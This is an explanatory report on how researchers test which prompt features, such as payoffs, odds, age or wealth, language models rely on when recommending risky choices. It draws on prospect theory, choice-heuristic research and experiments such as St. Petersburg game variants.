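# Which input features language models rely on when giving risky recommendations

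## What it means for advice to rely on a feature

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, based on training on very large amounts of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them whether to hold more shares, accept a settlement or take a bet. The replies read like considered advice, but it is hard to tell what in the question produced them. Economists, finance researchers and people who study the insides of neural networks have all worked on this problem, using different tools and sometimes different ideas of what would count as an answer.

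An invented prompt makes the difficulty concrete:

> I am 62 and comfortable with risk. I can have $3,500 for certain, or an 80% chance of $5,000 and otherwise nothing. Which should I take?

Suppose the model replies "Take the gamble." That is a risky recommendation: advice to take the option whose outcomes vary more or can be worse. (In other settings the recommendation is a number, such as the share of someone's savings to put into stocks.)

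A feature is any part or property of the prompt that someone could vary. Payoff features determine what the client can win or lose and how likely each result is. Here they are the sure $3,500, the $5,000 prize, the 80% chance of winning it, the worst outcome of $0, and the gamble's expected value. The expected value is the average result over many plays, or 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $4,000. This is $500 more than the sure sum, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, takes the gamble. Context features don't change the payoffs or their probabilities. They include the client's age, her remark about risk, the order of the two options, and the choice of "for certain" over "guaranteed".

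A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its recommendation. Researchers call a single change of this kind a counterfactual edit. For example, two models might both recommend the gamble, and those recommendations alone would not show that the models rely on different features. When the chance is cut from 80% to 60%, which lowers the expected value to $3,000, only model A switches to the sure sum. When the chance is restored to 80% and "comfortable with risk" is changed to "nervous about risk", only model B switches.

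Models differ in how closely their choices follow expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5-nano took a gamble in at least 98% of trials when its expected value beat the sure option and in under 1% when it fell short. GPT-4o-mini took 83% of the favourable gambles and 54% of the unfavourable ones, so something besides expected value strongly influenced its choices. Advice can also depend on context. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) found that models' investment advice mostly followed the client's stated risk tolerance. A human-like answer doesn't establish which features a model relied on. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models made cautious, human-like bids but did not adjust them as people do when the game changed.

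Changing one payoff feature "with the rest held fixed" can be impossible because the features are related by arithmetic. Lowering the chance to 50% also lowers the expected value, and keeping the expected value at $4,000 means raising the prize to $8,000. A researcher therefore needs a set of edits to separate reliance on the chance from reliance on the expected value. Redundancy is another problem. If the good odds and the client's remark would each be enough to produce "take the gamble", removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, and a researcher who looks only at the final answer will conclude that the model relies on neither.

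### From tokens to a recommendation

A finer measure than the final answer helps with redundancy, and it requires a little of the machinery. A model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "$5,000" may take up several. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

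h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, which in these models are the earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so information about the client's age can enter in the early layers and persist to the last. Researchers often look for such information as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. Like much of their field, they also use "feature" for these internal structures. In this report, "feature" on its own always refers to a feature of the prompt.

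At the last position the model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, "gamble" or "sure", then the strength of the recommendation is the log-odds:

log p(gamble) − log p(sure)

Zero means a tie, and a positive number favours the gamble. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that this quantity also equals the difference between the two logits, because converting logits to probabilities shifts both logarithms by the same amount.

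Log-odds show the effect of edits that don't change the model's answer. Suppose deleting "comfortable with risk" lowers the probability of "gamble" from 0.99 to 0.90, with the rest going to "sure". The model still recommends the gamble, but the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.2, which shows that the remark mattered.

They also fit the way economists model choice. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats the probability of the risky option as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference in value between the options. In log-odds that curve becomes a straight line. In the simplest version, where value is just expected value,

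log-odds = τ × ΔEV + b

ΔEV is the expected value of the gamble minus the sure sum, $500 for the 62-year-old client. The slope τ measures how strongly each extra dollar of ΔEV affects the recommendation, and b measures how much the model favors or disfavors the gamble when both options have the same expected value. Model A above has a large τ. In model B, τ is close to zero and the remark about risk changes b.

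The measure has three weaknesses. First, it compares only two answers, so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same log-odds as 0.75 and 0.25, although in the former case the model will almost certainly write something else, perhaps "it depends". Second, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between prompts, warns that the difference can also rise because the competing answer became less likely, which happens when an intervention simply damages the model. Third, the first token may not match the reply that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The models it tested are now old, but reading some of the written replies is an easy way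 to check for this mismatch.

### Why one answer is not enough

A chat model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. If a model recommends the gamble 70% of the time, two answers to the same question will differ in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who asked once, changed the client's age and asked again could easily mistake this random variation for reliance on age. Even with 100 answers to each version of the prompt, the difference between the two shares recommending the gamble has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a five-point shift caused by an edit would be hard to distinguish from chance.

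Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, doesn't make its output fully repeatable. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through four open models while varying the other prompts that shared the processor. Those other prompts can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding and so shifts the token probabilities. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Close calls between a gamble and a sure sum fall in the unstable range. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures count any difference in the text, so they don't measure how often a recommendation would change.

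Because a model's answers can vary between runs, researchers often repeat each question many times. Huang and colleagues collected 10 answers per condition at temperature zero and 30 at 0.7, and took medians. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, which was possible because they used models whose internals are public. Repeating a question on a single day also doesn't capture later changes to the model. Companies sometimes alter a model without changing its name, so *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls for researchers to report the model version and the date of each study.

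A further reason for repeated sampling is that, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the log-odds between "gamble" and "sure" reflect only the line of reasoning it wrote, out of many it could have written. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) deals with this by stopping the reasoning partway, sampling many continuations and counting how many reach each answer.

### Present, represented, correlated, causal

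"The model takes her age into account" can mean four different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What it means for the client's age | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "62" appears in the prompt | Read the prompt |
| Represented | The activations carry enough information to recover the age | Train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the age from activations |
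| Correlated | Across many clients, older ones get more cautious advice | Compare many prompts with their answers |
| Causal | Changing 62 to 35 and nothing else changes the advice | Make the edit |

Advice relies on a feature only if the feature causally affects the advice. Correlation is not enough, because features can be correlated with each other. For example, if the older clients in a test set also tend to call themselves cautious, advice that follows only the self-description will still correlate with age. Nor is it enough for the model to represent the feature, because a model can carry information that never affects its answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes this point about probes in general, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should therefore be used only to generate hypotheses.

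Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give a case from risky choice where the four do not coincide. A gambler who is down 100 francs and still at the table has a paper loss; once she settles up, the loss is realized. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for its next wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Their matched prompts described an outcome as still open or as settled, so the status of the outcome was present in the prompt.

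Gemma also represented whether a prompt was settled or open. Walsh and Barkett took the average difference between layer 18 activations for settled and open prompts as a direction. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled prompt scored higher along this direction. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs larger, but this difference shrank to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after they controlled for other properties of the prompts, such as their subject and the size of the earlier win or loss.

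Then they steered the model by adding the direction to its activations while it answered. Pushing toward "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the push, and pushing toward "open" raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero throughout. The direction therefore does not control the wagers, since pushing either way raised the average slightly.

Walsh and Barkett limit the result to one model, one layer and one steering method. Steering tested whether a particular internal direction drives the wager, not whether the words "still open" do, since those words might affect the wager by another route. Editing the prompt establishes whether the model relies on a feature, while intervening on activations tests which internal representation, if any, carries the effect.

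*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies tiny two-layer models that learn to close nested brackets in the right order. The correct computation for this task is known, which makes it easier to check whether a result merely reflects a poorly chosen direction. The researchers could recover both the depth of nesting and the identity of the bracket awaiting closure from the models. Deleting the depth signal did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the bracket awaiting closure cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link. Further interventions suggested that depth helps determine where attention goes, so the models may still make some use of it. Whether larger models giving financial advice behave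 like this is an open question, but the bracket results show that a feature's being readable is not enough to establish that a model's answer depends on it.

### The wrong feature and bad advice

Some context features ought to affect advice. If the $3,500 would cover the client's rent and she has no other savings, a 20% chance of getting nothing can outweigh an extra $500 on average. Her age affects how long she has to make up a loss. Ross and Lo separate willingness to take risk, which a client can state, from capacity for it, which depends on resources, time horizon and the need for ready cash. The standards for suitable financial advice require considering both. "Comfortable with risk" describes only willingness. Swapping the order of the options should not change the advice, because order has no bearing on willingness or capacity.

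So finding that a model relies on a context feature doesn't by itself show that the model is flawed. Sound advice also doesn't show that the model relied on the right features. A model that always recommends the last option listed will advise this client to take the gamble, which is defensible, but will advise her against it if she lists the gamble first. A model may also rely on age, as it should, and still advise badly by steering everyone over 60 away from every gamble, however small the stake.

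Judging that advice is bad requires a standard for good advice in that person's situation, and competent advisers disagree about what that standard is. Judging that advice relies on the wrong features requires different evidence, and it can be enough to agree on which features should count and which should not. Ross and Lo use this second kind of judgement for investment portfolios. They don't claim to know the correct allocation for any client, only that a single fact about the client should not come close to determining it.

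## The payoff features people weigh in risky choices

Psychologists made counterfactual edits to gambles long before anyone made them to prompts. *The Priority Heuristic*, by Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, revisits a well-known pair of problems from 1979. In the first, people chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, which is close to the choice facing the 62-year-old client, and 80% took the certain 3,000. In the second, they chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

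The second problem is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. The 4,000 option has the higher expected value by the same ratio each time (3,200 to 3,000, then 800 to 750), so someone who went by expected value would choose it in both problems. Someone who went by subjective utility instead of money would also give the same answer twice, because the division leaves the ratio between the options' expected utilities unchanged. Most people's choices therefore depended partly on something about certainty itself.

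### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is the best-known description of this behaviour. It makes two changes to expected value. Each amount becomes a subjective value, counted as a gain or a loss from a reference point (usually the person's present position), and each probability becomes a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both changes a formula. The value of x dollars is

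v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar counts slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts a little over twice as much as a gain of the same size. Because γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and middling and large ones too little.

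Take a 10% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $10. The formula turns the 10% into a weight of 0.186, or about 19%. The value of $100 is 100^0.88, or 57.5, and multiplying the two gives 10.7. A sure $15 has roughly the same value, so someone with these parameters would rather have the gamble than $14 in cash. The client's gamble goes the other way. Her 80% counts as only 61%, and her chance of $5,000 is worth about $2,840, well short of the sure $3,500. (This stretches the formula, since the largest prize in the 1992 experiment was $400.)

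The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, its expected value and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer series then narrowed down the gamble's cash equivalent, which is the sure amount at which the student switched. The students departed from expected value even though it was shown on the screen.

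| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Value from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

People overpay for a small chance of winning and to remove a small chance of losing, as they do when buying insurance. They avoid risk when a gain is likely but gamble to escape a likely loss. In a study of 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

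Tversky and Kahneman measured loss aversion with gambles that mixed wins and losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. Another comparison shows that whether an outcome counts as a loss is a payoff feature separate from its size. In a gamble with even chances of losing $20 or winning $50, the better outcome had to rise by $62 to make up for a $30 drop in the worse one. When every outcome was $70 higher, so that none was a loss, the better outcome had to rise by only $29 to make up for the same drop.

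These weights may not describe any particular person well. When the students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation with their first answers averaged only 0.55. Those who were more cautious about likely gains were not generally more cautious about losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that their data showed no general trait of risk aversion. The parameters also differ between sets of problems. Brandstätter and colleagues list estimates from two other studies, one with an exponent of 0.55 and γ of 0.70, the other with 0.33 and 0.75. In the same formulas, these estimates make the 10% chance of $100 worth about $4 and about 36 cents, respectively. Such estimates mean little apart from the gambles that produced them, including when researchers fit prospect theory to a language model's choices.

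### Checking features in order

Prospect theory can predict what people choose without describing how they arrive at it. Few people raise dollar amounts to the power of 0.88 in their heads. Brandstätter and colleagues proposed in 2006 that people don't weigh amounts against probabilities at all when a choice is hard. On their account people check a few features in a fixed order and stop at the first one that settles the matter. For two options that offer only gains, this priority heuristic runs as follows:

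1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the option with the higher minimum. (The tenth is rounded to a simple number such as 10, 20 or 50.)
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger maximum gain.

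The client's options have minimum gains of $3,500 and $0. The difference exceeds a tenth of the largest prize ($500), so the heuristic selects the sure sum without considering the 80% probability. In the second 1979 problem, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing (75% and 80%) are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic compares the maximum gains and selects the 4,000. It reproduces the switch without any special weighting of probabilities.

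Both theories predict that the client takes the $3,500, so that choice would not distinguish them, but raising her chance of winning from 80% to 95% would. The prospect-theory value of the gamble then rises to about $3,840, so prospect theory predicts that she switches to the gamble. The heuristic still stops at the first step, so it predicts that she stays with the sure sum.

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, against 77% for the 1992 version of prospect theory. However, they ran prospect theory with parameters taken from other sets of problems, to keep it from fitting noise, and those parameters transferred poorly. When fitted to the same problems it had to explain, prospect theory got between 87% and 99% right. The heuristic has the advantage of having no parameters to fit, although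 Brandstätter and colleagues based its order and thresholds on their reading of earlier experiments.

A more serious limit is that many of these problems offered options with similar expected values. When the choice is between a 74% chance of 88 points and an 86% chance of 19, the heuristic predicts that people will choose the 19, because the chance of getting nothing is 12 percentage points lower. Most people sensibly chose the 88. In a further set of 450 problems, the heuristic predicted choices little better than chance on the quarter with the widest gaps in expected value. Expected value alone did about as well there as any of the more complex theories. Brandstätter and colleagues accept this, and offer the heuristic only for difficult choices. Comparisons of people with language models should therefore use options with similar expected values, because when one option is much better,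 a model can agree with people while using almost any sensible rule.

### Nearly 10,000 choice problems

With only a few dozen problems, it is hard to tell whether a theory is wrong or its formula was a poor choice. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, addressed this with a dataset now known as choices13k. It covers 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier collection, and participants received a payment based on one of their choices. The researchers kept each theory's structure but used a neural network to find the best-fitting functions. For prospect theory, for instance, they still multiplied a value by a weight, but learned the shape of both functions from the data. They then tested every theory on problems that had not been used to fit it.

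Expected utility theory, which transforms the payoffs nonlinearly but uses the probabilities as given, predicted the majority choice in 81.4% of problems. Prospect theory predicted it in 82.3%, and a neural network that could use all the information about both gambles did so in 84.8%. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory.

These percentages are almost the same, partly because so many problems are easy. The models differ more in how well they predict the share of people choosing each option. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) quote mean squared errors of 0.0204 for the learned version of prospect theory and 0.0113 for Peterson's best interpretable model, which correspond to typical errors of about 14 and 11 percentage points.

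The better models closed the gap by letting the value of an amount depend on what the other gamble offers, whereas prospect theory values each gamble by itself. The best interpretable model switches between two value curves, only one of which is loss-averse, and between two probability-weighting curves, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged. The largest outcome, the smallest outcome and the spread of outcomes best predicted which value curve applied.

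These results partly support both theories. People seem to compare the options with each other, and the minimum and maximum gains matter, much as the priority heuristic predicts. But the successful models still multiply amounts by probabilities, a trade-off that people avoid according to the heuristic. Prospect theory's general form still holds, but with weaker distortions. When Peterson and colleagues fitted a single weighting curve to all the problems, it overweighted small probabilities much less than usual, so the 19% in the worked example is probably too high for this dataset.

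One of these problems offered a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% of people took the gamble. Its expected value is $31.70, its value under the 1992 formulas is about $37, and the priority heuristic selects it at the second step. All three accounts correctly predict the majority's choice, but about 29% of people chose the $27.

### Where people look and what they say

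Process studies track which information people look at as they decide, and in what order. In one common set-up, the amounts and probabilities are hidden behind boxes on a screen, and a box opens only while the mouse is over it. Eye-tracking studies leave everything in view and record where people look. In theory, someone using the priority heuristic should move between the options, comparing one minimum with the other, whereas someone weighing each gamble should move within it, from an amount to its probability.

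Brandstätter and colleagues cite a 1989 mouse-tracking study by Schkade and Johnson whose results fit strategies that check features in order. Stricter tests have since raised doubts about how widely such heuristics apply.

Where people look is only limited evidence of which features they rely on. Both theories allow that a person starts by reading everything, and the heuristic holds only that she then ignores most of it. Looking at "80%" therefore doesn't show that it affected her choice. People tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing, so gaze partly predicts choice, but they may look longer because they already lean toward that option. To find out whether a person relies on the 80%, a researcher has to change it and see whether her choice changes. The same objection applies to attention weights in language models, which some researchers compare with human gaze.

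Response times give another indirect test. If people stop at the first decisive feature, problems that need three checks should take longer than problems that need one. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students and found that, for gambles with two outcomes, the median was 10.1 seconds when three checks were needed and 9.3 when one was. For gambles with five outcomes, the medians were 11.8 and 10.3 seconds. The difference was small for losses (10.5 against 10.2 seconds) and could have been chance. Slower answers might also mean only that people found the options closer in value.

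The remaining approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *The Anatomy of Risky Choice*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff had 86 people make 20 risky choices and then explain each one in their own words. The researchers compiled nearly 50 possible reasons from formal theories, heuristics and basic motives, and used a language model to identify which ones each explanation mentioned. The reasons varied systematically from problem to problem and less from person to person. This fits poorly with any theory in which people use one procedure throughout, but is consistent with the switching between curves in the choices13k model.

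A simple model using these reasons predicted about 92% of choices it had not seen. This figure is not comparable with the 82% or 85% for choices13k, because people explained their choices after making them, and a reader can almost always tell which option someone took from an explanation like "I didn't want to risk getting nothing". People may also give a reason that sounds good but had little to do with the decision. The explanations are best read as evidence of which features people noticed and thought worth mentioning.

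### Repeated plays and the St. Petersburg game

The number of plays is a payoff feature too, because it changes the odds of losing money overall. A gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500 loses money half the time if it is played once. If it is played five times, it loses money overall only when all five plays lose, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Redelmeier and Tversky's classic 1992 study found that people were more willing to accept a gamble when they would play it several times.

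Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, used that study as a human benchmark for GPT models and also ran experiments with people. In one, 349 participants rated how likely they were to choose a sure option or a risky one. Repetition multiplied the odds of a riskier answer by about 7 in a medical scenario and by about 15 in a financial one. In a second experiment, with 210 participants and scenarios about creating online content and marketing products, repetition nearly doubled the odds. So people consistently lean towards more risk when a gamble is repeated, but how much more depends heavily on the scenario.

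Huang and colleagues gave language models the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third, with the prize doubling for each further toss. The chance of winning on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is infinite because there is no limit on the number of tosses, but people offer only small sums to play.

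In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so each doubling of a prize adds the same satisfaction. For a player with no other wealth, this makes the game worth $4. Prospect theory, with its 1992 parameters, again makes the game worth an infinite amount. Each further toss multiplies the value of the prize by 2^0.88, while its decision weight eventually shrinks by a factor of only 2^0.61, so the contributions grow without limit. Tversky and Kahneman had claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Neglect, which the formula leaves out, would explain the low bids.

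For variants of the game, Huang and colleagues compare changes in a model's bids with the direction in which they expect people's bids to change. People should bid less when a limit on the number of tosses removes the giant prizes, and more when they are richer or can play many times. This comparison can show that a model responds unusually, but it can't establish how many dollars a human-like bid should be.

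### Choosing for oneself and advising someone else

The people in all these experiments were choosing for themselves. An adviser might weigh a loss less because she doesn't bear it, or more because she may expect the client to blame her for it. The loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 doesn't measure either effect. Researchers who compare a model's recommendations with human choices are assuming that people would recommend what they would choose, and they need separate evidence for that assumption.

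Professional money managers show the same patterns as other people. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 of them a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing, and 68% chose the sure sum. The second problem was the same, except that both options now paid nothing in the range of results where both had paid $25,000. Removing an identical payment from both options shouldn't affect which is better, yet 77% now chose the option with the $75,000 prize. More than half of the managers made both of these choices, which is inconsistent with any version of expected utility theory.

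A language model could match human choices perfectly and still give bad advice. Brandstätter and colleagues recount that scholars in Bernoulli's day thought expected utility described both how sensible people reason and how they ought to reason. Later experiments showed that the two differ. Prospect theory and the choices13k models describe only how people choose, not how they should. Developers can also train a language model to imitate human choices. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict the share of people choosing each option in choices13k, without rewarding it for leaving anyone better off. Its errors fell between those of the two theories quoted above.

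An adviser who copied the median student in a 1992 study would tell a client to pay $14 for a 10% chance of $100. A client who did this a hundred times would spend $1,400 and win back about $1,000. But training every human tendency out of the advice would be just as wrong, since a client who needs the sure sum for rent has good reason to be cautious.

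## Changing the payoffs, odds and rules of a gamble

If a model changes its advice because the client listed the two options in a different order, that is a fault under almost any theory of good advice. Edits to payoff features are harder to interpret. Any reasonable adviser responds when the prize or the odds change, so observing that a model responds too isn't enough. A researcher has to predict beforehand how different advisers would respond, then change one feature and see which prediction the model matches.

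The usual benchmarks are someone who maximises expected value and a typical person, modelled here with the 1992 version of prospect theory. The table gives both benchmarks' predictions for the 62-year-old client, who is choosing between a sure $3,500 and an 80% chance of $5,000.

| Edit | Maximiser of expected value | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the gamble | Takes the sure sum |
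| Cut the 80% chance to 60% | Switches to the sure sum | Stays with the sure sum |
| Divide both chances by four (25% of $3,500 or 20% of $5,000) | Stays with the $5,000 | Switches to the $5,000 |
| Turn both amounts into losses | Switches to the sure loss | Switches to the gamble |

Which edit is useful depends on the model's first answer. If it recommended the gamble, cutting the chance to 60% is a good test, because a model that relies on expected value should now switch. If it recommended the sure sum, the same edit is nearly useless, because a typical person and a model that ignores the numbers and always plays safe would both stay with the sure sum. Dividing both chances by four tells them apart, because the typical person switches to the $5,000 and the model that always plays safe takes the likelier $3,500.

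When the answer is a number, such as the most a client should pay to play, its size matters as well as the direction in which it changes. Two models could both raise their bids when the client becomes richer but still give very different advice, if one goes from $8 to $14 and the other from $100 to $10,000.

### The St. Petersburg game with new rules

Huang and colleagues applied this method to the St. Petersburg game, in which a $2 prize doubles with every toss until the coin lands heads. They asked 28 models to state, as a single number, the most they would pay to play. The models came out between December 2024 and April 2026 and ranged from small open Qwen models to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning mode was off by default, so the models gave most of their bids without first working through the problem.

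Most models bid a modest sum for this game, although someone who maximises expected value would pay any price. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. At temperature zero, 25 did, with a median of $20. People also offer only small sums, so on this evidence the models' bids resemble those of humans.

Then Huang and colleagues stopped the game after 20 tosses. A player who has not thrown heads by then receives 2^20 dollars, a little over $1 million. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the expected value, as before, and the final consolation prize adds one more:

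(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + … + (1/2^20 × $2^20) + (1/2^20 × $2^20) = $20 + $1 = $21

For someone who maximises expected value, shortening the game lowers its worth from infinity to $21. A typical person, whose bid was already small, lowers it slightly or leaves it unchanged. Nobody should bid more than before, because the shortened game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less.

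Yet 25 of the 28 models at temperature zero, and 26 at 0.7, now bid according to the expected value of $21. (These counts also include any infinite or impossible bids.) Together with the medians, the counts imply that at temperature 0.7 at least 11 models offered $10 or less for the full game and then offered more for the shortened game, which is worse. This is the strongest result in the study, because it shows inconsistency without any assumption about how people behave. Plausibly, a model can bid the expected value of the shortened game, but the full game has no expected value that it can bid, so it gives a number that sounds sensible.

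Three other edits changed the number of plays, the player's wealth and the player's occupation. Huang and colleagues sorted each model's responses into three categories. "Computationally rational" responses sit at a mathematical limit, such as the $21 or everything the player owns. "Human-like" ones move in the direction that earlier research on people suggests, without reaching the limit. "Conditionally rational" covers the rest. At temperature zero the 28 models divided as follows:

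| Edit | What counts as human-like | Human-like | Conditionally rational | Computationally rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 20 tosses | A lower bid than in the full game | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 | A higher bid than for one play with $100, but below $100 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Wealth of $100 or $10,000 | A higher bid when richer, but well short of everything | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Low-, middle- or high-paid job | A higher bid at each step up | 4 | 24 | 0 |

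### One play or a hundred

In the repeated game, the player has $10,000 and pays the same price for each of 100 plays, so she can pay at most $100 a play. Fifteen models bid that maximum at temperature 0, and 13 did at temperature 0.7. Like people, those that had bid less for a single play took more risk when the gamble was repeated, but they raised their bids as far as the budget allowed.

That would be alarming advice, because the player would almost certainly lose money. Breaking even on a $10,000 outlay usually requires a single prize of $16,384 or more, which means 13 tails in a row, and the chance of getting one in 100 plays is about 1.2%. Someone maximising expected value would accept this for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but few clients would.

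The edit also changes both the player's total wealth and the number of plays. The comparison bid was for a player with $100 and one play, but in the repeated game she has $10,000 and 100 plays. Although her budget per play is the same, a higher bid could reflect either change.

An older experiment better isolates the number of plays. Zhou and colleagues offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nine gambles, to be played once or repeatedly. The prizes ranged from a 10% chance of 10,000 yuan to a 90% chance of 1,111 yuan, and the possible losses from 278 to 2,500 yuan. If the player loses whenever she doesn't win, each gamble has an expected value of 750 yuan per play. The odds therefore vary across the gambles while the expected value per play stays constant, whereas changing only the odds of a gamble would also change its expected value.

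Repetition multiplied a model's odds of taking the gamble by 1.82 (a coefficient of 0.597 in a logistic regression). For a single play, GPT-4's odds of taking it were 0.44 times those of GPT-3.5. The coefficients imply that repetition raised acceptance from about 87% to 92% for GPT-3.5 and from about 74% to 87% for GPT-4. The apparently larger effect on GPT-4 could be chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that both models reproduce the typical human pattern of taking more risk in repeated plays than in single ones. These models are several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that even they relied on the number of plays.

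The same paper reports much larger coefficients for repetition among people. One of them, 1.967, corresponds to the sevenfold rise in odds in the medical scenario. Comparing it with the 0.597 for GPT models doesn't show that people respond more strongly, because the scenarios, the answers and the regression all differ. Other coefficients describe people who had first read advice from a language model on how to decide. The advice made them more willing to take risks in single plays and less willing in repeated ones. This is evidence of how model-written advice affects people, but not of what the model relied on when writing it.

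### Wealth and occupation

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives a rough idea of how much wealth should matter. A player who owns $100 would pay about $8 for the full St. Petersburg game, and one who owns $10,000 would pay about $14. When Huang and colleagues stated in the prompt that the player owned $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid all or nearly all of the player's money, or gave an infinite bid. Only five raised their bids with wealth and kept them well below what the player owned. The counts were the same at both temperatures.

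Most of these models had offered modest sums when the prompt mentioned no budget. Adding "You totally have 10000 dollars now" gives the model information about the player's wealth, but it also puts a large number in a prompt that requires a numerical answer. Some models may simply have repeated that number. A control prompt that mentioned $10,000 for an irrelevant reason would help separate the two explanations.

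To vary occupation, the prompt described the player as a sorter of agricultural products, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington. It did not state the pay for these jobs, which averages about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000 respectively. Twenty-four models gave the same bid for all three jobs or put the bids in the wrong order at temperature 0, and 22 did so at temperature 0.7.

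This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each player's wealth equalled a year's pay, Bernoulli's formula would give bids of roughly $16, $18 and $19. Someone who followed it but rounded to the nearest $5 would bid $15, $20 and $20, and would fail the test for a human-like response, which requires the bid to rise at every step. The rule for the shortened game has the same flaw. A player with no other wealth who follows the formula values the full game at $4, and stopping it after 20 tosses lowers that value by less than a thousandth of a cent. The player's bid wouldn't change, so it wouldn't be classed as human-like either.

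### Asking for a human answer

Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question had a limited effect. Huang and colleagues compared 112 response patterns (28 models with four edits each). At temperature zero, 73 were not human-like and stayed in the same category, 11 were already human-like and remained so, 23 moved towards human-like, and five moved away. Nearly all the improvement came in the repeated game and the wealth test, while one model improved in the shortened game.

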